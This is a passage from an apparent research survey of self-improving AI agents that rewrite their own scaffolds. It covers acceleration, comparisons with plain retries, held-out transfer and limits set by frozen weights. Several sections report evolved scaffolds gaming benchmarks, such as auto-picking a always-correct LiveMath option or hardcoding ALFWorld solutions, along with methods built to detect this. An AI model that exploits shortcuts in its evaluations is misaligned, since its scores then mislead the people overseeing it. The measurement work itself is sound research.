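The GPT agents show that an agent can improve its means of self-improvement without becoming better at ordinary tasks. In generation 6, the adaptive line built a tool for reading the long records of earlier edits. The capability line copied it in generation 7, and both lines spent much of the remaining search refining it, for instance by adding filters and limits on output length. The final agents used this tool on none of the 269 benchmark tasks that Yang and colleagues examined. The GPT search was prompted to produce an agent better at improving agents,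 whereas the DeepSeek search was prompted to put task-solving first. Other tools were useful for both self-improvement and ordinary tasks, such as one for viewing selected lines of a file, which the GPT agents used on about 40 percent of the tasks.

### Faster improvement without acceleration

Other comparisons from a common starting point give mixed results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes one involving AIDE², another self-improving agent. AIDE²'s developers compared an agent it had produced with a human-built one to see which was the better improver. Each ran three times from the same start, and the two ended at 0.780 and 0.782, which the developers considered inconclusive.

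*RSIFlow* (2026) reports a much larger difference. The first version of its improver raised a starting agent's average on programming tests from 48.25 to 48.30, while the fifth raised the same agent's average to 68.86. But the second version lowered it to 46.32, and the fifth was hardly better than the first on tests of tool use. RSIFlow's improvers can also choose between three kinds of intervention, only one of which the paper labels a scaffold change. Both the first and fifth versions chose scaffold changes here, but the result is only indirect evidence about systems that can change only the scaffold.

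Pu and colleagues argue that such a test must separate the effect of the revised improver from the effects of extra resources and a better starting agent. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) comes closest to doing this. After one round of improvement, its developers copied the system and improved one copy with the original improver and the other with a revised one, using the same budget and the same held-out tests. The revised improver added 7.2 points on average and the original added 4.9. This is one comparison on one system, and it applies to agents with frozen models only to the extent that the weights stayed the same in both copies. Still, it suggests that an improver can become considerably better, since the revised one's gain was almost 50% larger.

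Even an advantage of that size is not acceleration, which requires each gain to be larger than the one before, or to take less work. Suppose that the first round adds *g* points and that each later round adds *r* times as much as the previous one. If *r* is below 1, the total approaches

$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1 - r}$$

With a first gain of 10 points, the total gain approaches 20 if *r* is 0.5 and 40 if *r* is 0.75. An improver that gets better can therefore double the total gain, even though progress still slows and stops. MetaRSI follows this pattern over five rounds. After the first round, gains averaged 3.8 points per round with a revised improver and 2.5 without one. Progress levelled off in the fifth round with the revised improver and in the fourth without it.

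A score that rises faster and faster would not settle the matter either. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, an agent has *L* components, *d* of them are faulty, and a task succeeds only if the *k* components it needs all work. The chance of success is

$$P = \left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

If an agent has 20 components and each task needs four, repairing one fault when ten remain raises the success rate by about 3 points, while repairing the last fault raises it by more than 18. The score rises faster with each repair even though the improver fixes one fault at a time and never gets better at it. To show that the improver is getting better, a study would have to measure how much work each comparable improvement takes over several generations.

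None of these studies has shown that. Where keeping the improver unchanged made a measurable difference on programming tasks, it lowered scores by about 10 points with 2024 models and 2 or 3 points with 2026 models, and the smaller drops may be noise. The larger effects in *Hyperagents* came mostly from getting an agent to work at all on an unfamiliar task. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not yet establish "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

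## Controlled comparisons with plain retries and unseen tasks

A rewritten scaffold can be useful even if the improver never gets any better. But a higher score may come from a better design, extra computation on each task, or overfitting to peculiarities of the tasks that guided the search. Several studies from the second half of 2026 try to separate these causes, and their results depend a good deal on the benchmark.

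### Retries against rewritten scaffolds on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues compared four methods on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method started from the same scaffold, whose only tool runs shell commands, and made five attempts at each task. The first two were the usual forms of test-time scaling, parallel sampling and sequential refinement. The third was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), an existing search procedure, without the part that fetches ready-made scaffolds from elsewhere. After each round of AHE, an improver read the records of all the tasks and rewrote the scaffold they shared. In the fourth method, the improver rewrote a separate scaffold for each task.

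The table shows averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each. With tests, every method could use the task's own tests as feedback, while without them the model had to judge its own work.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, one attempt | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
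| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Shared evolved scaffold | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Separate scaffold per task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the shared evolved scaffold scored slightly below the scaffold it started from. That gap is too small to mean much, because the starting scaffold scored 59.4 with GPT-5.4 mini in one part of the study and 56.9 in another, even though a single attempt doesn't use the tests. The gain from parallel sampling is more convincing because it appeared with all three models.

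When tests are available, the gap between 82.0% and 69.7% overstates the advantage of plain retries. Parallel sampling uses the tests to choose among five attempts, so 82.0% is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in five tries. The evolved scaffold's 69.7% is the success rate of a single attempt. On a fairer measure, which counts a success in any of the five rounds, the evolved scaffold reached 79.0%. That is still three points lower, so rewriting the scaffold brought no gain over plain retries.

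Retries of this kind need tests for every task, and a user with a new problem often has none. A search needs tests only while it runs, so the scaffold it produces could still be more useful than retries if it worked on other tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks for choosing the best version, and 34 held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, the score rose from 63.3 to 64.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1 with GPT-5.4, and fell from 54.4 to 53.0 with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2 both before and after the search.

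Each of these changes is about one success more or fewer in 68 attempts. A test this small could easily miss a real gain of a few points, but probably not one of 20 or 30 points. Doubling the number of rounds to ten with Claude Opus 4.6 did not help either, and the held-out score was 63.0.

The improver made sensible edits, such as telling the agent to produce the required files early and adding code that stops it from finishing while a file is missing. But when the improver worked on one task at a time, it mostly recorded the solution to a specific problem. In one task, the agent had to recover records from a damaged database, and opening the database deleted the file that held them. The improver added a rule to copy the files first, and the next attempt passed. Wang and colleagues argue that a competent agent can often rediscover such facts within a single attempt. Storing them saved time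 on tasks the agent could already solve, but the hardest tasks stayed unsolved and the prompts grew longer.

### Larger gains in unfamiliar games

The same researchers got the opposite result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games played on a colored grid. Nobody tells the agent the rules or even the goal. For each level it completes, the score depends on how many actions it needed compared with a person:

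$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that uses twice as many actions as a person therefore gets a quarter of the credit.

Both versions of the agent here started from VISTA, a strong human-built scaffold for these games, with its memory features switched off. One version kept this scaffold and learned only from its earlier play. The other could also write notes, instructions and tools for itself during the game. Both had up to 2,000 actions per game. Over the 25 public games, the editable scaffold raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of about 80 percent for both. Scores rose on 19 games with the first model and 18 with the second, so the gain did not come from a few lucky games.

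Much of the gain came from tools. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols that it could not reliably tell apart by sight. When it could only keep notes, it tried combinations for more than 1,400 actions and cleared one of the six levels. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished the game in 256 actions.

On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the agents started from the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex and had 12 hours per game. Rewriting the scaffold raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The average gain was about 11 percent, but the evidence is weaker because there were only five games and scores fell slightly on some of them.

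Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks, and that the remaining failures come from the model. The games leave more room for improvement, require the agent to adapt to something new, and give detailed feedback after every step. They add that current models may already be optimised for Terminal-Bench, or may not yet be able to revise a whole scaffold well. No experiment in the paper distinguishes between these explanations.

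The game results also concern a different kind of improvement, because the agent rewrites its scaffold for the game it is playing and nobody tested the rewritten scaffold on another game. The scaffolds being compared had the same limit on game actions, but they may have used different amounts of computation, since reasoning and running the agent's own tools don't count as actions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent ran its own tools about 130 times per game. Even so, the games are the clearest case in which a model-rewritten scaffold beat a good human-built one under a fixed limit.

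### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, start from a finished scaffold and work out where its gain came from. Let *H*₀ be the starting scaffold, *H*₁ the evolved one, and *S* the score on the search tasks. The researchers build two further versions. The first, *H*₀⁺, is the starting scaffold with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved scaffold makes ten times as many model calls, for example, the original agent might run ten times and take a majority vote. The second, *H*₁⁻, is the evolved scaffold with any detected shortcuts disabled. The gain then splits into test-time scaling *T*, overfitting *O* and a remainder *G*:

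$$T = S(H_0^{+}) - S(H_0), \qquad O = S(H_1) - S(H_1^{-}), \qquad G = S(H_1^{-}) - S(H_0^{+})$$

The three parts add up to the total gain, *S*(*H*₁) − *S*(*H*₀). An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and proposes how to match the computation, and a person checks both steps. They will miss some shortcuts, so *O* is a minimum and *G* is the most that could be general improvement.

One of their searches used SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. With the evolved scaffold, the agent solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks, a gain of 27.1 points. The scaffold included a rule that warned the model if its fix added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more, because successful fixes on the search tasks had been short. With this rule disabled, the agent solved three fewer tasks, so *O* is 6.25 points, or 23 percent of the gain. The evolved scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model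 calls as the original. To match this, the researchers gave the starting agent three attempts per task instead of two. It solved three more tasks, so *T* is also 23 percent of the gain. The remaining seven tasks, or 54 percent, are due to changes such as telling the model when an edit has left a file unchanged, feedback that could help in almost any software project.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search procedure, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain. Across these 21, overfitting accounted for 54 percent of the gain on average and test-time scaling for 14 percent. Averaging their results by benchmark shows how uneven the split is:

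| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (many varied answers to one question) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall average therefore reflects the choice of benchmarks as much as scaffold search. ALFWorld and LiveMath make up 13 of the 21 settings, and both contain regularities that are easy to exploit. CREATE rewards long lists of varied answers, so making more calls is an obvious way to score higher.

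The large remainder on SWE-bench is encouraging but does not guarantee that the scaffolds work elsewhere. For two of the five models, the method counted the whole gain as remainder, yet the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Those gains were only four and six of the 48 search tasks and may have been luck. The method counts lucky gains as remainder because they involve neither extra computation nor a visible shortcut.

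The split also depends on judgement. One evolved set of instructions for ALFWorld includes taking an object to the microwave and heating it there. Ding and colleagues count this as overfitting because it encodes how the simulator works, but an engineer building an agent for that simulator might well write the same instruction.

### A scaffold that stopped calling its model

The most extreme result came from ALFWorld, where Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the improver for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that solved none of the search tasks at first. The scaffold grew from 66 to 503 lines of code. It contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The code identified each task by its wording and chose every action by rule. It solved all 50 search tasks without ever calling the language model.

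This program also solved 93.3 percent of the held-out tasks, including some of types not used in the search, so a standard held-out test would have counted it as a great success. Ding and colleagues think that Claude had already learned the benchmark and wrote this knowledge into the code. The Gödel Agent similarly replaced its prompts with an exhaustive search for the Game of 24. Such a program is good for a job that never changes, but rules that match exact wording may fail if someone describes the same task differently. The score also doesn't measure the small model's ability, because the program no longer used that model.

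### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

All three search procedures in the study exploited a flaw in LiveMath. Many of its questions include an option stating that one of the other options is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 search questions and was always right. One search wrote code that picked it automatically, and the other two added instructions to prefer it. The option also appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and it is always right there too. The scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71, or 31 percent. Holding out questions did not expose the shortcut because the held-out questions have the same flaw.

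In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts of this kind by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks, but not the tasks or answers themselves. They then check whether the evolved scaffold's advantage over the starting one shrinks. If it does, some of that advantage depended on the presentation. In their system, CHASE, one AI agent improves the scaffold and another looks for changes that destroy the improvement. Any such change that also works on fresh tasks becomes a test that later scaffolds must pass.

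One example is OfficeQA, where the agent answers questions from a collection of US Treasury documents. An early scaffold told the agent to keep track of the unit of every number, which sounds like good general advice. It beat the starting scaffold by 8.2 points on the search tasks. After the second agent changed the format of search results, the same scaffold was 5.1 points worse than the starting one. The researchers suspect that the scaffold relied on units appearing in their usual places.

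The effect is clearest on Syn-Ledger, an artificial benchmark with shortcuts that the researchers planted and could remove. On 208 tasks, a scaffold from HarnessEvolve, a rival method, beat the starting scaffold by 11.7 points with the shortcuts present and by 3.0 points without them. The drop in its lead is statistically significant, and the remaining lead could be due to chance. However, removing the shortcuts also cut the starting scaffold's score from 82 to 15 percent, so the shortcuts were much stronger than any that a real benchmark is likely to contain.

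On SWE-bench Pro, reformatting the bug reports and reordering the fields in tool output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points. The scaffold from CHASE kept 10.48 points of its 11.43-point gain, though CHASE had used the same change as a test during its search. The comparison covered only 21 tasks with five runs each, so HarnessEvolve's loss amounts to five fewer successes in 105 runs. The result shows how a benchmark-wide shortcut could inflate scores on real programming tasks, but the sample is too small to estimate by how much.

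### Studies that report transfer

Other studies find that evolved scaffolds do work on unseen tasks. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the largest held-out test, searching on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and testing on the other 450. Its system forbids any edit that mentions a particular task, test or piece of project code. Before each edit, the improver must check whether the change would still help with an unfamiliar software library. The system also prompts the task agent to report what hindered it, and develops instructions and executable code separately before merging them.

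With GPT-5.4, the score rose from 54.0 to 66.0 percent on the search tasks and from 51.6 to 60.4 percent on the held-out tasks. The held-out gain is about 40 more tasks solved, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. AHE reached 63.0 percent on the search tasks but only 54.7 percent on the held-out tasks. The finished scaffold also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 70.2 to 73.6 percent without further search.

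A comparison of partial versions shows that systems with the same search score can perform differently on held-out tasks. A version with the agent's feedback and the ban on task-specific edits, but without the merging step, scored 66.0 percent on the search tasks and 55.8 percent on the held-out ones. The complete system had the same search score but scored almost five points higher on the held-out tasks.

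Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not compare their scaffold with plain retries, so some of the gain may come from extra computation on each task. Their held-out tasks come from the same collection of projects as the search tasks, with almost half from Django. On other benchmarks, banning task-specific edits may not be enough to make gains carry over to unseen tasks. When Zhu and colleagues applied the method to OfficeQA, the resulting scaffold scored 64.0 percent on 76 held-out questions, four points below the starting scaffold, although the margins of error were about nine points either way.

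*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) tested transfer more broadly. The same model, running on the same scaffold, both solves tasks and rewrites that scaffold. The scaffold started as 49 lines of code and went through five rounds. Each round used 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks. The scores below are averages over held-out tasks from those benchmarks. The last column shows scores for Codex or Claude Code with the same model.

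| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Change (95% interval) | Human-built scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.8 |

The gain for GPT-5.6 Sol is fairly reliable, because three independent searches ended within a point of one another. Of the two weaker models, one gained less and Luna's score fell.

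Xu's largest gains were on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Wang and colleagues had found none. On 29 held-out tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.7 to 84.7 percent and GLM-5.3's from 50.6 to 63.2 percent. The agents in both studies began with little more than a shell, so it isn't obvious why the results differ. The studies used different models, improvers and search tasks, and both held-out sets are small. Together, the results suggest that a search can find something useful on this benchmark, but not reliably.

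Xu also ran the GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold on five benchmarks not used in the search. The average score rose by 12.5 points, almost entirely because of BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a large collection of documents and the score rose from 34 to 90 percent. The starting scaffold passed all command output to the model, and on 65 tasks the output was so long that the run crashed. The evolved scaffold shortened the output and solved 57 of those 65 tasks. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, small enough that the true gain could be zero.

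A limit on output length also improves results on new tasks, but any experienced engineer would have included one. With GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. But with GLM-5.3, over half the gain came from tasks on which it had previously finished with a wrong answer. Xu did not compare either model's gain with the gain from plain retries.

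Gains on one set of tasks can also fail to carry over to others. After two more rounds focused on another benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 10.4 points on that benchmark's image and video tasks but lost 2.7 points on average across the original five. One new rule had made a category of earlier tasks impossible to complete. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that gains shrank as tasks became less similar to those used in the search. It tested a scaffold developed on three tasks about making software faster or more efficient, scored from 0 to 1. The scaffold raised scores by 0.12 on those tasks, 0.06 on others of the same kind and 0.03 on tasks of that kind with a different model. It made no clear difference on unrelated tasks.

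### What this means for earlier scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but without a held-out test or a comparison with plain retries. Ding and colleagues attribute only about 5 percent to overfitting on SWE-bench alone, so their broader figure of 54 percent should not be used to discount this gain. Held-out results from other systems are a better guide. On the same benchmark, HarnessCompass kept about three-quarters of its gain on unseen tasks and AHE about a third. The earlier estimate for the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot falls between the two, with a gain of 14 points on mostly new tasks against 24 on the search sample. In its own transfer tests, the agent's changes helped on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others, which is also consistent with only part of the gain carrying over.

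The lack of a retry control matters more. On Terminal-Bench, five attempts and a set of tests raised the starting scaffold's score by 14 points without any redesign. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent would probably also have solved far more than 20 percent of its tasks if given the search's budget and tests. The better editing tools are still useful because they don't need tests for each new task, but the 30-point rise doesn't measure how much the design improved.

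The main doubt about the agents that ADAS and the Gödel Agent produced is again whether plain retries would do as well, since ADAS did use held-out questions. In the later comparison, a simple five-way vote beat Meta Agent Search on GPQA, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench. SelfSearch is less exposed to overfitting because its agents saw no benchmark tasks during the search, but some of its 11-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 could still come from test-time scaling.

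The starting point affects all these numbers. Xu's search began with 49 lines of code and eventually matched Codex and Claude Code. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine began with a crude file editor and eventually matched OpenHands. So on programming benchmarks, large gains have mostly come from agents rebuilding what human engineers had already worked out. The ARC-AGI-3 agents, by contrast, started from a scaffold that engineers had already tuned for those games and still improved on it considerably.

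## How far the fixed model limits the gain

The frozen model normally still writes the code and makes the decisions, no matter how good the scaffold is, so the gains from rewriting the scaffold should have a limit. Two papers from 2026 make mathematical arguments about this limit, but neither quantifies it. Comparisons between models are more informative, particularly about whether it matters that the same model improves the scaffold and works inside it.

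### A ceiling that depends on the weights

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* is a preprint from the company OnCorps, whose researchers drafted it with substantial help from AI. Its argument begins with a simple fact about scores that have a maximum. Let *V*(*z*) be the quality of a draft *z* on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of tests it passes, and let ηₜ be the gain in round *t*. Quality cannot exceed 1, so all the gains together cannot exceed the room left above the first draft *z*₀:

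$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0)$$

If every round brings some gain, the gains must shrink towards zero. The same holds for any other fixed maximum.

The researchers apply this to an agent with frozen weights *W* and a scaffold that it can rewrite. They make two assumptions and prove neither:

1. Rewriting the scaffold can bring new solutions within reach even though the weights stay the same.
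2. For any given weights there is a highest quality, *V*\*(*W*), that no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

Under the second assumption, the agent levels off at or below *V*\*(*W*), and only a change to the weights or the model's architecture can raise that limit. Under the first, progress toward the limit may be uneven, because a new tool can let the agent solve problems it could not solve before. For example, an agent might write and keep a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check fixes it previously could not check. The researchers verified the algebra with Lean, a proof-checking program, but this cannot establish whether the assumptions describe real agents.

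Some evidence supports the first assumption. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, finished one of the ARC-AGI-3 games only when it could write its own tools. The OnCorps researchers propose a more systematic test but have not run it. They would keep the model fixed and add abilities one at a time, starting with running tests, then searching code, and finally writing tools and keeping them. At each stage they would count the tasks the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If that count levels off at a higher value after an addition, the new ability lets the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before; otherwise, it has at most saved time.

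The second assumption is almost the same as the conclusion it is meant to support. It is also doubtful for agents that can use outside help. The Gödel Agent got its best scores by calling stronger models, and the best performance a scaffold can reach this way no longer depends on *W* alone.

### Shrinking gains on a capped score

The preprint also reports an experiment with two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had four rounds to fix 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller, related benchmark to SWE-bench Verified. The agents revised their fixes but not the scaffold, so the results concern repeated revision in general.

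With Sonnet, the best score so far rose by an average of 0.156 in the first revision, 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. These gains total 0.253, so the first attempts cannot have averaged more than 0.747. Each gain is about 0.43 times the one before. If that ratio continued, all later revisions together would add only about 0.02, and the total gain would approach 0.275.

Part of this decline comes from running out of unsolved problems. The average includes runs that had already succeeded, which could gain nothing more because the program stopped calling the model after a success. The number of Sonnet runs that could still improve fell from 113 to 49 out of 275, and the remaining ones were probably harder. Revision helped 42 percent of these runs in the first round, 36 percent in the second and 22 percent in the third. The shares for Haiku were about 16, 7 and 9 percent. Sonnet,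 the stronger model, was therefore much better at improving its own work, even though Haiku had more failures left to fix.

Even a cleaner experiment would not reveal a limit on ability, because any score with a maximum must level off. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, and an agent can at first do only the one-hour tasks. If the length of task it can handle doubles every round, its score rises from 25 to 50, 75 and 100 percent, then stops because the test has no harder tasks, even though the agent is still improving.

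Shrinking gains on an open-ended measure do not prove there is a ceiling either. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum eventually passes any number. According to the preprint, an agent whose scaffold keeps expanding while its gains shrink will still level off, but this is true of a capped score and not in general. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how fast the gains shrink, and three rounds are far too few to tell.

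### What self-editing can compute

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* considers which problems an agent could solve in principle, given unlimited time and memory. Let *A* be everything outside its own code that the agent can consult, such as a database. The theory groups together all yes-or-no problems that some program with access to *A* can solve:

$$\mathcal{C}(A) = \{D : D \le_T A\}$$

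The expression *D* ≤ₜ *A* means that a program with access to *A* always finishes and answers every case of problem *D* correctly. By the main theorem, if an agent that revises itself using only *A* always finishes with the right answer to *D*, then *D* was already in 𝒞(*A*).

A fixed program with the same access can solve everything that the self-editing agent can solve, because it can imitate the agent step by step. It stores the agent's prompts, tools and improver as data, so when the agent rewrites its improver, only the stored data changes.

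Access to a new resource can raise the limit. Suppose an agent gains access to a source *E* whose answers no program could work out from *A*. The agent can then solve new problems by passing questions to *E*, without changing its own code. The limit becomes 𝒞(*A* ⊕ *E*), where *A* ⊕ *E* stands for *A* and *E* combined.

This theorem is very little help in judging how much a frozen model limits an agent, because it applies equally to rewriting a scaffold and changing the weights. Running a language model is an ordinary computation, so a computer without the model could in principle do the same arithmetic. By this measure, the model adds nothing to what a computer can solve. Training adds nothing either, because trained weights are a finite file that a program could have contained from the start.

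It also doesn't limit practical progress. An agent might save each answer it works out and look it up the next time. It would then answer more and more questions quickly, even though the set of problems it could solve in principle stayed the same.

The paper's experiment, which uses simple programs instead of language models, measures a practical gain of this kind. A program learns a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions, and its score is the share of possible inputs whose answers it has settled, averaged over the learning period. After a change in which inputs were common, a program that revised its own questions averaged 50 percent, while one that kept its old questions averaged 9 percent. A standard method that picks the most useful question at each step reached 53 percent in about a ninth of the time.

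Missing information is a limit that matters more in practice. Let *v*(*w*) be everything an agent can observe in situation *w*, and let ℓ(*w*) be the correct answer. If two situations look the same but have different answers,

$$v(w_0) = v(w_1), \qquad \ell(w_0) \ne \ell(w_1),$$

then no rule based on those observations gets both right. If a user has privately chosen one of two goals and nothing the agent can see depends on the choice, rewriting the scaffold will not reveal it. Nor could it supply the facts that GPT-3.5 probably lacked on the graduate science questions.

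### Comparing the effects of models and scaffolds

In the OnCorps experiment, the choice of model explained about half of the variance in the results. When a problem counted as solved if at least 60 percent of its tests passed, Sonnet solved 85 to 89 percent of the problems and Haiku solved 44 to 49 percent. When every test had to pass, Sonnet solved 71 to 75 percent and Haiku solved 29 to 38 percent.

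This does not show that models matter more than scaffolds, because the only part of the setup the researchers varied was what the agent saw from its previous attempt: nothing, its code, or its code plus the tests it still failed. They found no clear effect, but with 55 problems the experiment had little chance of detecting one. Replacing the whole scaffold can matter much more. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold beat its starting scaffold by about 40 points, as large as the gap between Sonnet and Haiku here.

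An older method expresses the gains from better scaffolds and prompts as equivalent amounts of training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the "compute-equivalent gain" in four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with computation *C*.
2. Measure its score *p*\* with the improvement added.
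3. Estimate the training computation *C*′ that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the improvement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

One of their examples uses Google's PaLM models. On school mathematics problems, the version with 62 billion weights scored higher than the version with 540 billion when only the smaller model's prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the training computation was roughly proportional to the number of weights. The better prompt therefore improved scores on those problems by at least as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training computation (540/62) would have.

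That figure is now out of date. Davidson and colleagues calculated it from other researchers' published results, and when they repeated the calculation with somewhat newer models, step-by-step prompting brought smaller gains. The measure also leaves out the computation used when the model runs. One scaffold let GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 on a programming test, a gain of more than 10, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem. The measure is not meaningful for tasks that a model cannot do at all without a scaffold.

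### Whether weaker models gain more

*HarnessX* (2026) reports the broadest comparison of how much different models gain. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the scaffolds, and three other models worked inside them. Each search lasted up to 15 rounds. In each round, the agent had two attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. The table shows each model's starting and best scores.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
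|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 83.6 → 94.8 | 76.9 → 97.8 | 53.0 → 97.0 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 60.0 → 76.0 | 55.0 → 73.0 | 36.0 → 49.0 |
| GAIA (multi-step research questions) | 73.8 → 83.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 | 20.3 → 37.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 55 tasks | 76.4 → 87.3 | 45.5 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 41.8 |
| τ³-Bench (customer-service conversations) | 89.6 → 95.0 | 76.2 → 90.7 | 93.5 → 94.6 |

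The paper concludes that weaker models gain more because a better scaffold can prevent many of their mistakes. On average, Qwen, the smallest of the three models, gained 18.7 points, GPT-5.4 gained 14.3 and Sonnet gained 10.6. But Qwen's lead comes entirely from the ALFWorld benchmark. Without it, Qwen's average gain is 12.4 points, GPT-5.4's is 12.7 and Sonnet's is 10.5. Ding and colleagues also found a scaffold that solved ALFWorld tasks without calling its model, so a high score there may be weak evidence of what the model can do.

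On the four benchmarks other than ALFWorld, the new scaffolds eliminated 37 to 52 percent of Sonnet's failures but only 17 to 24 percent of Qwen's, although Qwen had more failures to begin with. Qwen's remaining failures probably depended more on what the model itself could do. Even with its best scaffold, Qwen scored 36 points below Sonnet's starting score on GAIA and 35 points below it on SWE-bench Verified.

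All these scores are probably too high, because each is the best result from a search and was measured on the same tasks that guided the search. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the score peaked at 63.6 percent in the third round and fell to 50.9 percent by the fifth. The researchers did not test any of the scaffolds on held-out tasks.

### One scaffold or several

GPT-5.4's lack of progress on GAIA came from relying on a single scaffold, not from a limit set by its weights. That scaffold's score peaked at 73.8 percent and then fell to 49.5, as changes that helped with some tasks caused failures on others. In a second search, *HarnessX* kept several versions of the scaffold and sent each task to the version that had done best on it before, and the score rose to 87.4 percent.

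This result only seems to contradict the claim in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that picking the best answer from several agents cannot raise the ceiling above the best single agent's. The paper's proof compares the highest quality that each agent can reach on any task, whereas a benchmark score is an average over many tasks. If one scaffold solves only the first five of ten tasks and another solves only the last five, choosing the right one for each task solves all ten.

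But a user with a new task has no record of which scaffold works best on it. If there is no reliable test of the answers, the agents can vote, but a majority vote succeeds only when fewer than half of them are wrong. The OnCorps researchers compared 30 agents, made by running two models from one company with different instructions. At least half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 problems, or 42 percent, and all 30 failed on some problems. The average agent failed on 36 percent, so voting did not help. Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but the researchers did not test this.

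### When the same model proposes and executes

In *HarnessX*, a strong model designed scaffolds for weaker ones. The outcome can be quite different when a weak model has to improve itself. STOP made results worse on average with GPT-3.5, and in Xu's experiments GPT-5.6 Luna lost nine points by rewriting its own scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites a study by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This approach beat human-designed procedures when the model was strong but did worse than them when the model was medium-strength.

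It helps to separate the model that proposes changes from the model that executes the tasks. As a rough approximation, the gain from a search is

$$\text{gain} = F \times q \times p$$

where *F* is the share of tasks that the executing model fails at first, *q* is the share of those failures that a better scaffold could fix, and *p* is the share of the fixes that the proposing model finds. Take some made-up values. A weak model fails 60 percent of its tasks, a strong one fails 20 percent, and in both cases a better scaffold could fix half of the failures. A strong proposer finds 80 percent of the fixes and a weak one finds 10 percent.

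| Proposer | Executor | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 24 points |
| Strong | Strong | 8 points |
| Weak | Weak | 3 points |

Both observations can be true because the weak model gains most when a strong model works on its scaffold and least when it has to do that work itself. The results for Qwen3.5-9B suggest that *q* also tends to be lower for weak models, which would reduce the first and third gains.

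In the evaluation-free search by Ren and colleagues, the same model fills both roles. The table shows success rates before and after the search. Opus 5.5 started with a different scaffold, mini-swe-agent, which is an established agent built by humans.

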